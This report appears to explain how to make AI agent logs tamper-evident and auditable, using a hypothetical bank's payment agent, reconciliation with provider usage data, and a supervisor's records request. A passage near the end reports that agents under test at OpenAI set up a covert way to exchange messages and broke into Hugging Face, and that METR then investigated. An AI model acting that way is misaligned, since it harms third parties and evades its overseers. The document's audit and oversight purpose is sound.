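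Bindschaedler and colleagues tested such forks. Neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree exposed any of them, but when the system also published its roots on a public blockchain, it exposed forks at all ten positions tested.

The same problem arises in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that web browsers use to check a site's identity. A certificate company that issued a false certificate for a bank's website would want to hide it from the bank. Each log publishes signed roots and gives inclusion and consistency proofs, so the bank can search for certificates issued in its name. But a dishonest log operator could leave the false certificate out of the version it shows the bank and include it in the version it shows the victim's browser.

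The standard's original solution was "gossip", in which the programs that use a log pass its signed roots to one another and compare them. As *NovaFabric* notes, the standard left the details of gossip for later. A protocol by Ewa Syta and colleagues instead has a group of independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it. The bank's auditor and regulator could likewise accept only checkpoints that agreed witnesses have countersigned. The bank would then need the witnesses' help to show the auditor and regulator different histories.

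SCITT, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is developing a more general framework, which was originally meant for software supply chains. A company signs a statement and submits it to a "transparency service", which adds it to a verifiable log and returns a receipt. The bank could submit each checkpoint and keep the receipt as proof of submission. It would still need some assurance that the service shows everyone the same log. According to Figuera, as of May 2026 none of the working group's drafts covered AI agents' tool calls, so the bank would have to agree on the format with its examiners.

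A public blockchain can also hold checkpoints, and anyone can read them without first agreeing on a witness. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend it mainly for disputes between organisations that have not chosen a neutral party in advance. They accept that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the auditor is already known. This is the bank's situation, since it knows its auditor and its supervisor.

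### How long a change stays invisible

The bank can alter an event without trace until a checkpoint that covers it reaches the witness. If the bank sends checkpoints every hour on the hour, it can change the record of a 10:42 payment for 18 minutes and that of a 10:01 payment for 59 minutes. The table shows how many events, on average, the bank could still alter at the end of each interval. The fees are for publishing roots on a low-cost blockchain network, at the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed.

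| Checkpoint interval | Events still open to change | Checkpoints in 30 days | Blockchain fees in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 42 | 43,200 | $99 |
| Ten minutes | 417 | 4,320 | $10 |
| One hour | 2,500 | 720 | $1.65 |
| One day | 60,000 | 30 | $0.07 |

Under the same assumptions, each checkpoint costs almost $7 on Ethereum's main network, or about $5,000 a month if the bank publishes them hourly. Sending checkpoints to an audit firm over an ordinary internet connection involves no such fees, and each checkpoint is only a few hundred bytes. Cost is therefore a poor reason for the bank to choose a daily interval.

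The right interval depends on who might change the log. If a bank learns in March about forged invoices from January, it is too late for the bank to alter the January records undetected, whether the window for doing so lasted an hour or a day. Short intervals matter mostly against people who can act within minutes, such as an intruder who erases his traces immediately or an employee who plans a theft in advance.

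The bank might also delay a checkpoint deliberately and blame a network fault, so the witness should know when to expect each checkpoint and report any that are late. A delay would not prove misconduct, but an examiner would know which events to compare with other records.

### Write-once storage

Checkpoints only reveal a deletion, while write-once storage prevents it, at least until a date the customer sets. Amazon S3's version, Object Lock, has two retention modes and a separate legal hold.

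| Setting | Who can delete a record early | Who can loosen the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Governance mode | Anyone with a special bypass permission | The same people |
| Compliance mode | Nobody, including the account's root user | Nobody; the customer can only extend the period |
| Legal hold | Nobody while the hold is in place | Anyone with permission to remove the hold |

In governance mode, the bank decides who has the bypass permission. This protects records against accidents and most employees, but an administrator who controls permissions may be able to grant himself the bypass. Compliance mode is better for evidence because the only way to remove a record early is to close the whole AWS account, which other people in the bank would probably notice. Microsoft and Google also offer write-once storage.

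Even in compliance mode, management can set a shorter default retention period for records the bank has not yet written. Someone can also save an altered event under the same name, and S3 will store it as the current version while keeping the old one. An ordinary delete request hides the file behind a marker without removing the locked version. An examiner who downloads only the current versions could see an altered log, so she should ask for a list of all versions and delete markers.

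The lock also protects only events already saved to locked storage, so if the bank's software holds events for an hour before saving them, somebody can edit them first. The bank should save events there as soon as they occur. It should also send checkpoints to a witness, so that an outsider can recognise the original log.

### Erasing personal data and destroying keys

A locked, hash-linked log seems to conflict with the GDPR, which may require the bank to erase personal data. If a self-employed plumber asks the bank to erase his account number and has a right to have it erased, removing the number from an event would change the event's hash and make a lawful erasure look like tampering.

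The solution is to keep personal data outside the part that the chain or tree covers. The log entry contains the time, the decision and a hash of the event's content. The bank encrypts each event's content with its own key and stores it separately. To erase the plumber's data, the bank destroys the key. The content becomes unreadable, but its hash stays in the entry, so every later hash and checkpoint still matches. This also works with compliance mode, because the encrypted file can remain in locked storage while the bank keeps the keys elsewhere.

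*aiAuthZ* handles expired records similarly. It clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain as a new event. An examiner can then see that a decision took place, what its outcome was, and when the content was cleared.

How the bank makes its keys affects whether deleting a key erases the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each event's key from a batch key, which makes it easy to give an auditor the keys for three events out of a thousand. But deleting one event's key doesn't erase that event, because anyone with the batch key can derive the key again. To erase it, the bank would have to destroy the batch key and protect the other events another way. Independent random keys make erasure simpler, but the bank then has to store 1.8 million new ones a month.

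The remaining hash can also reveal information. The set of valid account numbers is limited, and someone with a list of the bank's suppliers could hash each supplier's number and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and destroy that value along with the key. Whether the result satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction and on what the rest of the entry reveals, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge.

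A bank that can erase a plumber's account number by destroying its encryption key can also erase the evidence of a forged invoice. Every checkpoint would still match, so checking the hashes alone would not reveal the deletion. An examiner should also try to decrypt a sample of events, and ask for a reason and an approval for each destroyed key.

Amazon's CloudTrail can help with this because it records what people do in an AWS account, including requests to destroy keys. It also produces signed digests of its own log files. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that relying on these digests means trusting AWS, which is a problem if AWS is a party to the dispute. But AWS is not a party to a dispute between the bank and its supervisor, and the bank does not have AWS's signing key.

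Crosby and Wallach handle routine deletion differently. Each branch of their tree can include a summary of the events below it, such as the latest date until which the bank must keep any of them. The bank can then use the summaries to prove that it deleted only events whose retention period had ended. This suits an 18-month schedule better than an individual deletion request, because the reason for such a request isn't a property of the event.

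### Logging inside attested hardware

A bank that controls the logging machine can change the logging software as well as the log. Attested hardware could reveal a change to the software. It uses the protected processor area and remote attestation described earlier for private inference. Here, though, the bank's gateway runs inside the protected area, and the examiner uses remote attestation to check it.

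When the gateway starts, the processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The examiner compares this hash with the hash of a published version that somebody has reviewed. The gateway can also create its log-signing key inside the protected area, so the bank's administrators never have a copy. If the bank later rewrote an event, it could not produce a valid signature for the new version.

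The protection has several weak points. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it depends on the particular hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software, and the manufacturer's systems. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that the hardware runs whatever code it receives, so an attested gateway with a badly designed filter would still keep poor records. A bank that owns the machine can also open it. It could restore an old copy of the disk to erase recent events, though checkpoints held by a witness would reveal the restoration.

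For agent logs, attested hardware is still mostly a proposal. Bindschaedler and colleagues list an attested gateway as future work, and Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, does the same for his logging system. NovaFabric does not include attested hardware. The underlying technology is mature enough for other uses. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use it to protect fingerprints and cloud companies sell it as confidential computing.

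A simpler option would be for the model's provider to sign each response. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider could then discard the text, and the bank still couldn't alter its own copy without invalidating the signature. Providers do not generally offer this. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Amazon Bedrock had audit logging but did not sign individual calls. Anthropic signs the blocks that contain a model's extended reasoning so that its own systems can recognise them when a customer sends them back, but this doesn't let an outside auditor verify them. Signing whole responses, with public keys that anyone could use to check them, would remove much of the doubt about transcripts that only the customer holds.

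### Measured costs for AI agents

Several systems from 2026 apply these methods to agents, and their designers have measured how much they slow an agent down.

| System | Measured cost | Changes that the test revealed | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes an event | Edits, deletions, reordering and forks, with published roots | Entries written after an attacker takes over the machine |
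| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | 174 microseconds a request, including identity checks | Edited entries and forged signatures | Deletion from the end |
| PunkGo, by Zhang | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds an action | An event edited directly in the database | Someone with full control of the machine who rebuilds the tree |

Even the slowest of these would add only about 40 milliseconds to one of the bank's 30-event sessions, far less than the model takes to write a single response. At 512 bytes an event, 18 months of Agent Flight Recorder's entries would add about 17 gigabytes to a log of about 660 gigabytes. In AuditWeave's tests, hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as plain recording, but the ratio is that large because plain recording only meant adding items to a list in memory, one of the fastest things a program can do.

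Some designs would need more work before a bank could use them. PunkGo handles about 400 actions a second, but it takes longer to produce a proof as the log grows. At 10,000 entries, a proof took 19 milliseconds. Zhang, who built PunkGo for people who run agents on their own computers, abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log had become too slow. The bank would reach 100,000 entries on its second day, though Zhang thinks the problem can be fixed.

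The evidence is good enough to conclude that these methods add too little overhead to justify leaving them out. The evidence on how well they would catch a company determined to alter its logs is weaker, because the designers ran the tests themselves, mostly on prepared data. Agent Flight Recorder's main results come from simulated agents, and it used only 38 events from real runs, to check speed and storage. Its fork test comes closest to the case of a bank rewriting its own history, and detection in that test depended entirely on the externally published roots.

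Other work is at an earlier stage. *Mandato* (2026), which combines signed permissions for agents with a chained audit trail, aimed to add no more than 5% to typical tool times but had only planned the measurements. NovaFabric has built checkpoints that several witnesses sign, but still labels them experimental. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes a signed receipt for every tool call and claims that an agent therefore can't act undetected, but this holds only if every call passes through the software that signs the receipts. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder protects the events it receives but can't show that it received them all.

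## Finding events that never entered the log

Hash chains, checkpoints and write-once storage protect an event only after it reaches the log. An examiner can use them to confirm that the record of the bank's €18,240 payment has not changed since January 14, but not that the record was true when the software wrote it or that the agent made no other payment that morning. Checking the hashes won't reveal an omission, which is an event that took place but never entered the log. To find one, an examiner has to compare the log with records that someone else holds, a process auditors call reconciliation.

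### How events go missing

The bank could turn logging off for an hour, or for one type of payment. When logging resumes, the software links the next event to the last one it recorded, so the chain has no break. The checkpoints would show only that the log grew more slowly than usual. If the bank left out one session a day, even the slowdown would be invisible, because the number of invoices changes from day to day.

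An agent can also run through an account that isn't connected to the log, often without any intention to hide it. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* notes that employees turn to personal or unapproved AI tools when they have no convenient approved ones. Anthropic warns that if developers sign in to Claude Code, its programming agent, with a personal account or another organisation's key, the company's zero data retention (ZDR) agreement does not cover those sessions. A company can configure its developers' machines to require company logins. An employee who avoids the bank's log by using a personal account may leave a fuller record with Anthropic, which retains conversations on consumer plans, but an examiner would first have to learn that the account exists.

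A department could instead use another provider or run a freely downloadable model on the bank's own machines. If it ran the model itself, no AI company would count the requests or send an invoice.

Finally, an entry can be false when it is first written. The bank's software could record that a clerk approved a payment when nobody had, or that the account number matched when it didn't. An examiner who only counted events would miss this, because the total would be correct.

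### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep under zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider doesn't keep its own copy of the conversation, which would be the best evidence that an event is missing from the log. Some metadata about requests remains, but not their content.

Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* reports how many tokens an organisation used in each minute, hour or day. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers charge by the token. The report can separate usage by model, by workspace and by API key, the code a program uses to identify itself to the provider. Anthropic suggests using the data to check a company's internal records against its bills. *Get Token Usage Over Time* describes a similar report for Claude Enterprise plans, which also counts requests and lets customers look back up to 365 days.

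Anthropic does not expressly say that it keeps these totals under ZDR, but it almost certainly does, because it defines ZDR as not storing prompts and responses, and it still has to bill ZDR customers for their tokens.

OpenAI's position is similar. Its usage report gives customers the number of requests made to its models, which they can group by API key. OpenAI's rules on where it stores data define "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content, including usage statistics and billing information. Its ZDR terms restrict only customer content, so they give no reason to think that OpenAI discards system data. The bank should ask how long OpenAI keeps it.

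Both companies also keep some results from their safety filters, and Anthropic does so under ZDR. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can contain prompts, responses and filter results, and ZDR removes only the customer's content. The filter results and the limited alerts from each provider's new monitoring system would rarely help the bank's auditor, because they concern misuse of the model, not wrong payments.

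Anthropic keeps a longer record of administrative changes. According to its *Query the Activity Feed*, the feed includes them along with logins, files and projects, and Anthropic keeps it for six years. An auditor could search it for signs of a workspace or key that the bank left off its list. Recording starts only when the customer first enables the Compliance API, and Anthropic does not add most earlier activity afterwards. If the bank enabled it in June, an auditor examining January would probably find nothing in the feed.

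Retention terms can differ across the bank, so the auditor should ask which ones applied to each part during the period. An Anthropic customer with ZDR can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR on particular models from a particular customer after written notice. Under one replacement arrangement, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs that its staff may review only if the law requires it. Under another, meant for severe risks, it may keep content that its filters flag, and staff may read it. The provider would then have a second copy of some conversations, but the auditor would need the provider's cooperation or a legal order to use it.

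### Getting usage figures from the provider

The bank can't lower the provider's count of its requests, but it can edit a report before passing it on, so the auditor should get the figures herself. Anthropic's report for Enterprise plans can be retrieved with a key that has permission to read analytics, and the bank could issue one to the auditor. She could also ask the provider to confirm the total directly, as auditors ask a company's bank to confirm the company's balance.

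A reviewer should start with the ungrouped total, because a grouped report can leave out some usage. When a customer groups Anthropic's Enterprise report by model or product, for example, the report lists at most 100 groups per time period and has no row for the rest. At a large company that groups usage by team, the list could omit a small team's agent even though the overall total includes its requests.

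Invoices are a cruder check, but both companies normally keep them for several years for tax and accounting. If the bank paid $30,000 for a month's 60,000 sessions, a missing 1% would be worth $300 and a single missing session 50 cents. A discount or a price change could hide either. Invoices are more useful for finding unlisted accounts. The auditor can search the bank's payments for AI companies whose services the bank did not list, then ask for the logs from those accounts.

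### Records held by others

If the bank reaches its model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's CloudTrail service records the time of each ordinary call to the model and the login that made it. By default, customers can search the past 90 days of these records and can't edit or delete them. The auditor can look up each call on this list, so it is more useful to her than a total. After 90 days, she depends on a copy that the bank chose to save, so the bank should set up that copy before the audit period begins and have AWS sign it.

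Customers of Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) have another possible count, because the system writes files of what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data" to their storage. Customers reportedly can't read this data directly, as its name suggests. The bank's auditor could still count the files and compare their times with the log, but this would work only if she knew how many exchanges each file covers. The bank can also delete the files, and it needs to keep them for only 30 days.

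Sequence numbers can reveal omissions inside the log. If the bank numbers sessions in order as they start, and a month's numbers run from 400,001 to 460,000, the log should contain 60,000 sessions for that month. A missing number shows that something started and left no record, though some gaps are innocent because many databases skip a number when an operation fails. The method fails if the bank stops the counter along with the logging, or renumbers the sessions before a checkpoint reaches the witness. The numbers are stronger evidence if an outside service issues them, since the bank would have to request one before each session and could not take it back.

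Banks, suppliers and other counterparties hold the most useful records for checking a payment agent's log. The receiving bank records the amount, account and time of each payment, and usually keeps those records for years. The invented bank also settles its payments through accounts at a central bank or at other banks, and the auditor can request statements directly from them. If the invented bank removed a payment from both its log and its payment system, the balance on those statements would no longer match its books.

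These records also help expose false entries. If the log gives the supplier's usual account number but the money went to another account, the receiving bank's record will differ. A false approval is harder to expose, because the auditor would have to check whether the clerk was logged in at the time, or ask the clerk.

A rejected invoice leaves no payment record, but the supplier may know that it sent the invoice and was never paid. Auditors often ask suppliers for a statement of all their invoices, and they could use these statements to look for sessions missing from the log. A supplier who helped forge the invoices would not answer honestly, so the auditor should choose which suppliers to ask.

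| Outside record | Does it survive under ZDR? | How long does it last? | How can the customer influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage totals | Almost certainly | Up to 365 days in Anthropic's Enterprise report; ask for other products | By using another account or model |
| Provider's invoices | Yes | Usually several years | By using another account or model |
| Anthropic's Activity Feed | Yes | Six years | By enabling it late |
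| Receipts signed by the provider | Yes, if the provider issues them | As long as the customer keeps them | By discarding one, unless they are numbered |
| Sequence numbers | Yes | As long as the log | By stopping the counter, or renumbering before a checkpoint |
| Cloud operator's log | Yes | 90 days by default in AWS | By choosing what to save for longer |
| Counterparties' records | Yes | Usually several years | Only with the counterparty's help |

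### Reconciling a month of sessions

Suppose the bank's auditor examines April 2027. The provider's figures point to 60,000 sessions, but the log contains 59,400.

The provider's usage reports count requests or tokens, while sessions are groupings made by the bank's software, so the auditor can't compare the two figures directly. If every session makes ten requests to the model, 60,000 sessions make 600,000 requests. The provider counts 600,000 and the log contains 594,000, which leaves 6,000 to explain. In practice, the number of requests per session varies, so the auditor should compare requests first and convert them to sessions only at the end.

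Retries are a common innocent cause of missing entries. If a connection fails after the provider has processed a request, the bank's software sends it again. The provider counts two requests, but the log may contain only the one that returned an answer. The agent framework should have recorded both attempts, close together and with the same input.

Test traffic is another, because the provider counts requests from developers trying out new versions of the agent along with all the others. The bank can separate these requests by giving tests their own API key and workspace. Requests that developers make on the test page of Anthropic's console have no key, so they appear separately when the auditor groups usage by key.

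Time zones can distort the comparison at the start and end of the month. If the bank is in central Europe and counts April by local time, its month begins at 10 pm on March 31 in UTC, the standard time that computer systems often use. A provider's report that starts at midnight UTC will omit the first two hours of the bank's month and include two extra hours at the end. Using UTC for both counts removes this difference. The auditor should also repeat the comparison a few weeks later, in case the provider has added late data.

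The auditor's results might look like this:

| Cause | How the auditor checks it | Requests explained |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | Match each failed attempt with the repeated request and the provider's count for that minute | 2,300 |
| Test traffic | Count requests from the test key, and confirm that it can't reach the real payment system | 2,900 |
| Clock differences | Recount both records in UTC | 100 |
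| No innocent cause found | Compare each hour, then match payments | 700 |

Where she can, she has to test each explanation against a record held outside the bank, because a bank that wanted to hide 600 sessions could call them retries or tests. A real retry uses about as many input tokens as the first attempt, and the provider's count should rise in the same minute. The permissions in the identity system show whether a "test" agent could have released real money.

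The remaining 700 requests represent about 70 sessions. Suppose those sessions all fall within one hour on April 13, when the bank says its logging software failed. The bank averages 83 sessions an hour, so a failure of about 50 minutes would explain the number. Such a failure should also have left error messages, and sessions for all kinds of suppliers should be missing. If the log is missing only one supplier's sessions from that hour, a general failure is not a credible explanation.

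The auditor then lists the payments that the agent's login released during that hour and checks them against the receiving banks' records. The bank can't reconstruct what the model read, but it can review the invoices again by hand and record the gap openly. For the sessions that produced no payment, the auditor may never learn more than how many requests they made.

Matching totals would not have proved that the log was complete, because the bank could have deleted ten sessions and added ten invented ones. Comparing token counts makes this harder, since the invented sessions must also contain the right amount of text at the right times. But a careful forger with access to the usage report could write sessions that match it. The auditor should therefore match individual payments as well as totals.

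### What a sample can find

Auditors usually examine a sample because reading every record takes too long. To find omissions, they have to draw the sample from an outside list, such as the payments on a settlement statement, and look for each item in the log. Sampling the log itself can expose false entries, but it can't reveal events that were never recorded.

If a share `f` of sessions is missing, a randomly chosen session is in the log with probability `1 - f`. The auditor finds no gap only if every session in her sample is there. For a sample of `m` sessions, the chance that she finds at least one gap is therefore:

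`1 - (1 - f)^m`

The formula treats the choices as independent, which is a good approximation when the sample is small compared with the whole list. If 1% of sessions are missing, a sample of 300 has a `1 - 0.99^300`, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. The table shows the same calculation for the bank's 60,000 sessions.

| Missing sessions | Share missing | Chance that a sample of 300 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
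|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 600 | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 60 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.0017% | 0.5% | 57,000 |

Sampling is good at detecting repeated omissions. If the bank never logs payments above a certain amount, or its software loses one session in a hundred, checking 300 sessions will probably reveal it. The same check will almost certainly miss a single omitted session, such as one in which a manager told the agent to ignore a warning. Even if the auditor finds all 300 sessions in the log, she can say with 95% confidence only that less than about 1% are missing, so several hundred sessions from that month could still be absent.

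Only full reconciliation reliably catches a targeted omission. For payments, this means checking every payment on an outside list against the log, which always reveals a missing session if the list includes the payment behind it. A program can compare 60,000 payment references with the log in seconds, and the auditor needs to review only the mismatches. Sampling remains useful for checks that need human judgment, such as whether the agent followed the payment rule.

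Sessions without a payment are harder to match because the provider's usage totals don't identify individual sessions. The best available check is to compare the bank's log with those totals minute by minute. At 20,000 requests a day, the provider counts about 14 a minute on average, so a missing session of ten requests could stand out. But 2,300 unrecorded retries a month would cause a false mismatch about once every 19 minutes. The bank can prevent most of these by logging every attempt, including those that fail.

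### Signed receipts and verifiable inference

A receipt from the model's provider would let the auditor reconcile individual requests without giving up ZDR. For each request, the provider could do the following:

1. It hashes the prompt and response together with a random value.
2. It adds the time and the next number for the bank's account, and signs the result.
3. It sends the receipt and the random value to the bank, then discards the text.
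4. It keeps only the latest number it has issued.

The auditor would ask the provider for that last number and the bank for every receipt up to it. If receipt 4,217 were missing, the bank would have to explain what happened to that request. Without the numbers, the bank could hide a session by throwing away that session's receipts.

Some of the necessary parts already exist. Anthropic hashes prompts for its caching feature, which saves computation when a customer resends the same text and is available under ZDR. It holds those hashes in memory and deletes them soon after they expire. A diagnostic option briefly keeps a fingerprint made of hashes and estimated token counts to compare with the next request. Customers can't use these hashes to prove what they sent, but they suggest that a provider can process a hash of a customer's text without breaking a ZDR promise. Under the scheme above,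 the provider wouldn't need to keep the hash.

The customer could leave out some of Anthropic's signed reasoning blocks, or some of the receipts in *Tool Receipts*, without the omission being revealed by those that remain. The services that an agent calls sign Figuera's receipts, which makes them closer to what an examiner needs. If a receiving bank signed a numbered receipt for each payment, the invented bank could not remove a receipt from its log unnoticed.

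Verifiable inference goes further than a receipt by aiming to prove that a particular model produced a particular response from a particular prompt. Researchers have built cryptographic proofs of this for language models, but producing one takes far longer than running the model. Attested hardware is faster but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. Either method could show that the bank had not substituted a cheaper model or invented a response, but would not by itself reveal an omitted session, because the bank could leave out that session's proof too.

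Anthropic is also testing a feature that exports telemetry, the kind of operational records that OpenTelemetry's conventions describe, to a service the customer chooses, which then keeps the data under its own retention rules. The bank could choose a service run by its audit firm, which would receive records as the agent worked instead of months later. Some of these records come from software in the bank's own environment, so the bank could alter them before sending them. It could also turn the export off. An auditor who compared the records with the provider's totals each day would notice an interruption while the bank's staff could still remember the cause.

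## Answering a request and checking what is handed over

On June 7, 2027, the invented bank's supervisor asks for every record of 40 payment sessions from January 13 to 15. The supervisor is investigating forged invoices and found the payments in the records of another bank, where a paper supplier has its account. The supervisor's letter gives the amount, time and reference of each payment. The invented bank keeps its log for 18 months, so it still has the sessions, which come to about 1,200 events, or 24 megabytes.

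### How the bank answers

The bank's lawyers first confirm that the letter is genuine by calling the supervisor on a number they already have, because a fraudster could forge such a letter to get suppliers' account numbers. They check which legal power the supervisor is using, then agree on the scope in writing. "Every record" might mean only the prompts and responses, or it might also include the gateway's log, the payment system's entries, the clerks' approvals and the payment rule in force in January. If the bank chooses the narrow reading without asking, the examiner may later suspect that it hid the rest.

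The bank suspends deletion the same day. The hold should cover all 6,000 sessions from the three days, because the examiner may widen the request and the sessions take up only 3.6 gigabytes. It should also cover the encryption keys, the random values added before hashing, and the lists that connect labels to documents. If the bank let its January records in Anthropic's 30-day monitoring store expire in February, it should tell the examiner now.

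Staff find the sessions by looking up each payment reference in the payment system and following it through the gateway's record to a session number. Searching for the supplier's name would be less reliable, since a forged invoice may spell it differently. Suppose the staff find all 40 sessions, plus three in which the agent rejected earlier versions of the same invoices. The supervisor could not have listed those three because they led to no payment. The bank should still disclose them and keep a copy of the searches it ran.

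The bank exports each event exactly as its software hashed it, and can add a readable copy, such as a spreadsheet. Each event comes with an inclusion proof of at most 800 bytes, which adds less than a megabyte for the 40 sessions. The bank should describe the file format so that the examiner can check the proofs with her own software instead of having to trust a program supplied by the bank.

Inclusion proofs don't show that the bank delivered every event in a session. To let the examiner check this, the bank can hand over the log entries for all 180,000 events from the three days, without the events' content. These entries take up about 92 megabytes, at the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured. The examiner can then rebuild that part of the Merkle tree and search the entries for the session numbers.

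Some of the content may be privileged. Suppose the agent opened a memo from the bank's lawyers about a dispute with the supplier in two sessions. If the bank withholds the memo, it should leave both events in the export, with their times and hashes, and state why the content is missing. A separate list, which US lawyers call a privilege log, gives the memo's date, author and recipients. The examiner can then challenge the claim of privilege, and an independent lawyer can check the memo against its hash to confirm it is the document the agent read.

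Masking part of a document changes its hash, which makes the copy harder to verify. If the bank's software hashed each field separately when it recorded the event, the bank can hide a clerk's name and still prove that the amount and account number are unchanged. If the software hashed only the whole document, the examiner can't verify the masked copy without seeing the original. The bank should also give each person their own substitute name, such as "clerk A", and use it throughout. If it replaces every name with "employee", the examiner can't see that one clerk approved 11 of the 14 payments that the agent referred.

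The bank records who handles each file, when, and what they change, along with the file's hash before and after. If the IT department's export and the lawyers' copy have different hashes, this record shows where the change occurred.

Finally, an employee who did the work certifies the export. The certificate should list the systems staff searched and those they did not, the searches they ran, the number of items they withheld, and any known logging failures on the three days. Just calling the records "complete" is too vague to be of much use.

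### How the examiner checks the export

The examiner gets the checkpoints directly from the witness, in this example the bank's audit firm, because the bank could have replaced its own copies. She needs the checkpoints from January 13 to 16 and the latest one, with the time the witness received each.

She then verifies the proofs and checks each document against the hash in its log entry. A failed check may come from a formatting error, so she should ask for the original file before she suspects tampering.

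Next, she compares the bank's session list with outside records. She asks the institutions that settle the bank's payments for their payment lists for the three days. Suppose those lists show 5,100 payments from the agent's account, and her software matches all but three to a session. Those three were made within two minutes on January 15, when the bank says the gateway restarted. The cloud company's log can confirm when the gateway restarted, but not what the agent did during the restart.

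The examiner should also choose some sessions nobody has offered her. She could pick 50 other payments from the settlement lists and ask for their sessions by the next day. If the 40 requested sessions are in perfect order but many of the 50 lack content, she should ask whether someone repaired the 40.

An investigation of OpenAI shows why the choice of records matters. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to exchange messages and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limits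 of this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from agents that had used the main message board.

METR tested the larger collection by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it because many had gaps. The test was useful, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The bank's examiner can run a better test because settlement records come from outside the bank.

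The examiner should interview the people who administer the log, one at a time. She can ask who is able to turn logging off, when it last failed, who can destroy a key, and what they did after the letter arrived. She can also have them open the settings and repeat a search while she watches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes how outsiders should audit AI companies, argues that an auditor needs to know who is responsible for what and what incentives people had when they wrote a document. Knowing this helps the examiner decide how far to trust the other evidence. METR questioned nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put its datasets together.

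She also compares what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for examining banks' use of AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an action outside an agent's approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The law firm also advises banks to make sure human review is more than "a nominal click". If clerk A approved each of those 11 payments within three seconds, the log would prove that the approvals took place but suggest that he hadn't read the invoices.

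### Three forms of access

The supervisor asked for a delivered copy of the records. It could instead have sent the examiner to read them under supervision on the bank's premises or systems, or arranged standing read-only access in advance.

| | Delivered copy | Supervised reading | Standing read-only access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks | Hours after arrival, but visits are short | Immediate |
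| Confidentiality | A copy leaves the company | The content stays with the company | An outsider can read the log at any time |
| Cost | The company prepares each export | Both sides need staff on site | Expensive to set up and protect, cheap for each request |
| Company's chance to prepare | Greatest | Smaller, but the company can see what the examiner opens | Smallest |

A delivered copy gives the examiner time to work with her own tools, and the bank can't watch what she looks for. But the bank has days or weeks to decide what to include, and the supervisor has to protect another copy of sensitive data.

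Supervised reading suits material that a company won't let out of its control. OpenAI let METR's team read the agents' unedited reasoning but allowed it to publish only 30 direct excerpts. The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They planned a two-day visit but worked on site for six days over three visits because their early findings raised new questions. A bank's examiner should likewise keep the right to make further visits.

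The company's cooperation can also influence what investigators write. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR wrote that the removals did not affect anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version on the forum LessWrong, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. A banking supervisor is in a stronger position than METR was, because it doesn't need an invitation.

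Standing access leaves the bank the least time to prepare, because the examiner can look at the log without warning. She can also compare it with what she saw a month earlier. *Frontier AI Auditing* criticises one-off assessments of AI companies because their systems change so often, and the bank's agent changes often too. But anyone who stole the examiner's login could read the bank's records, and clerks might write less if they thought the supervisor was always reading. Standing access also achieves little if the supervisor has no staff to read the log.

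The bank and its supervisor could combine the three methods. The examiner could have standing access to the log entries without their content, which would let her count sessions and notice gaps. She could ask for a copy of the sessions she wanted to study, and go to the bank's premises to read any document that the bank couldn't mask properly.

### When nobody can open the records

If the bank finds on June 8 that it can't decrypt ten of the 40 sessions, it should tell the supervisor at once, keep the encrypted files and look for another copy of the key.

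The examiner should find out when and why the bank lost the key. The cloud company's log may show who asked to destroy the key and whether they asked before or after June 7. If the bank destroyed it in March on its ordinary schedule, the loss may be innocent, but the bank should explain why a key for January's records expired after two months. If the bank destroyed it after the letter arrived, it broke its legal hold.

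For the ten sessions, the examiner can fall back on the payment system's entries, the other bank's records and the original invoices. These show the payments but not what the agent read. If the audit firm or another custodian holds a second key, that custodian can open the files.

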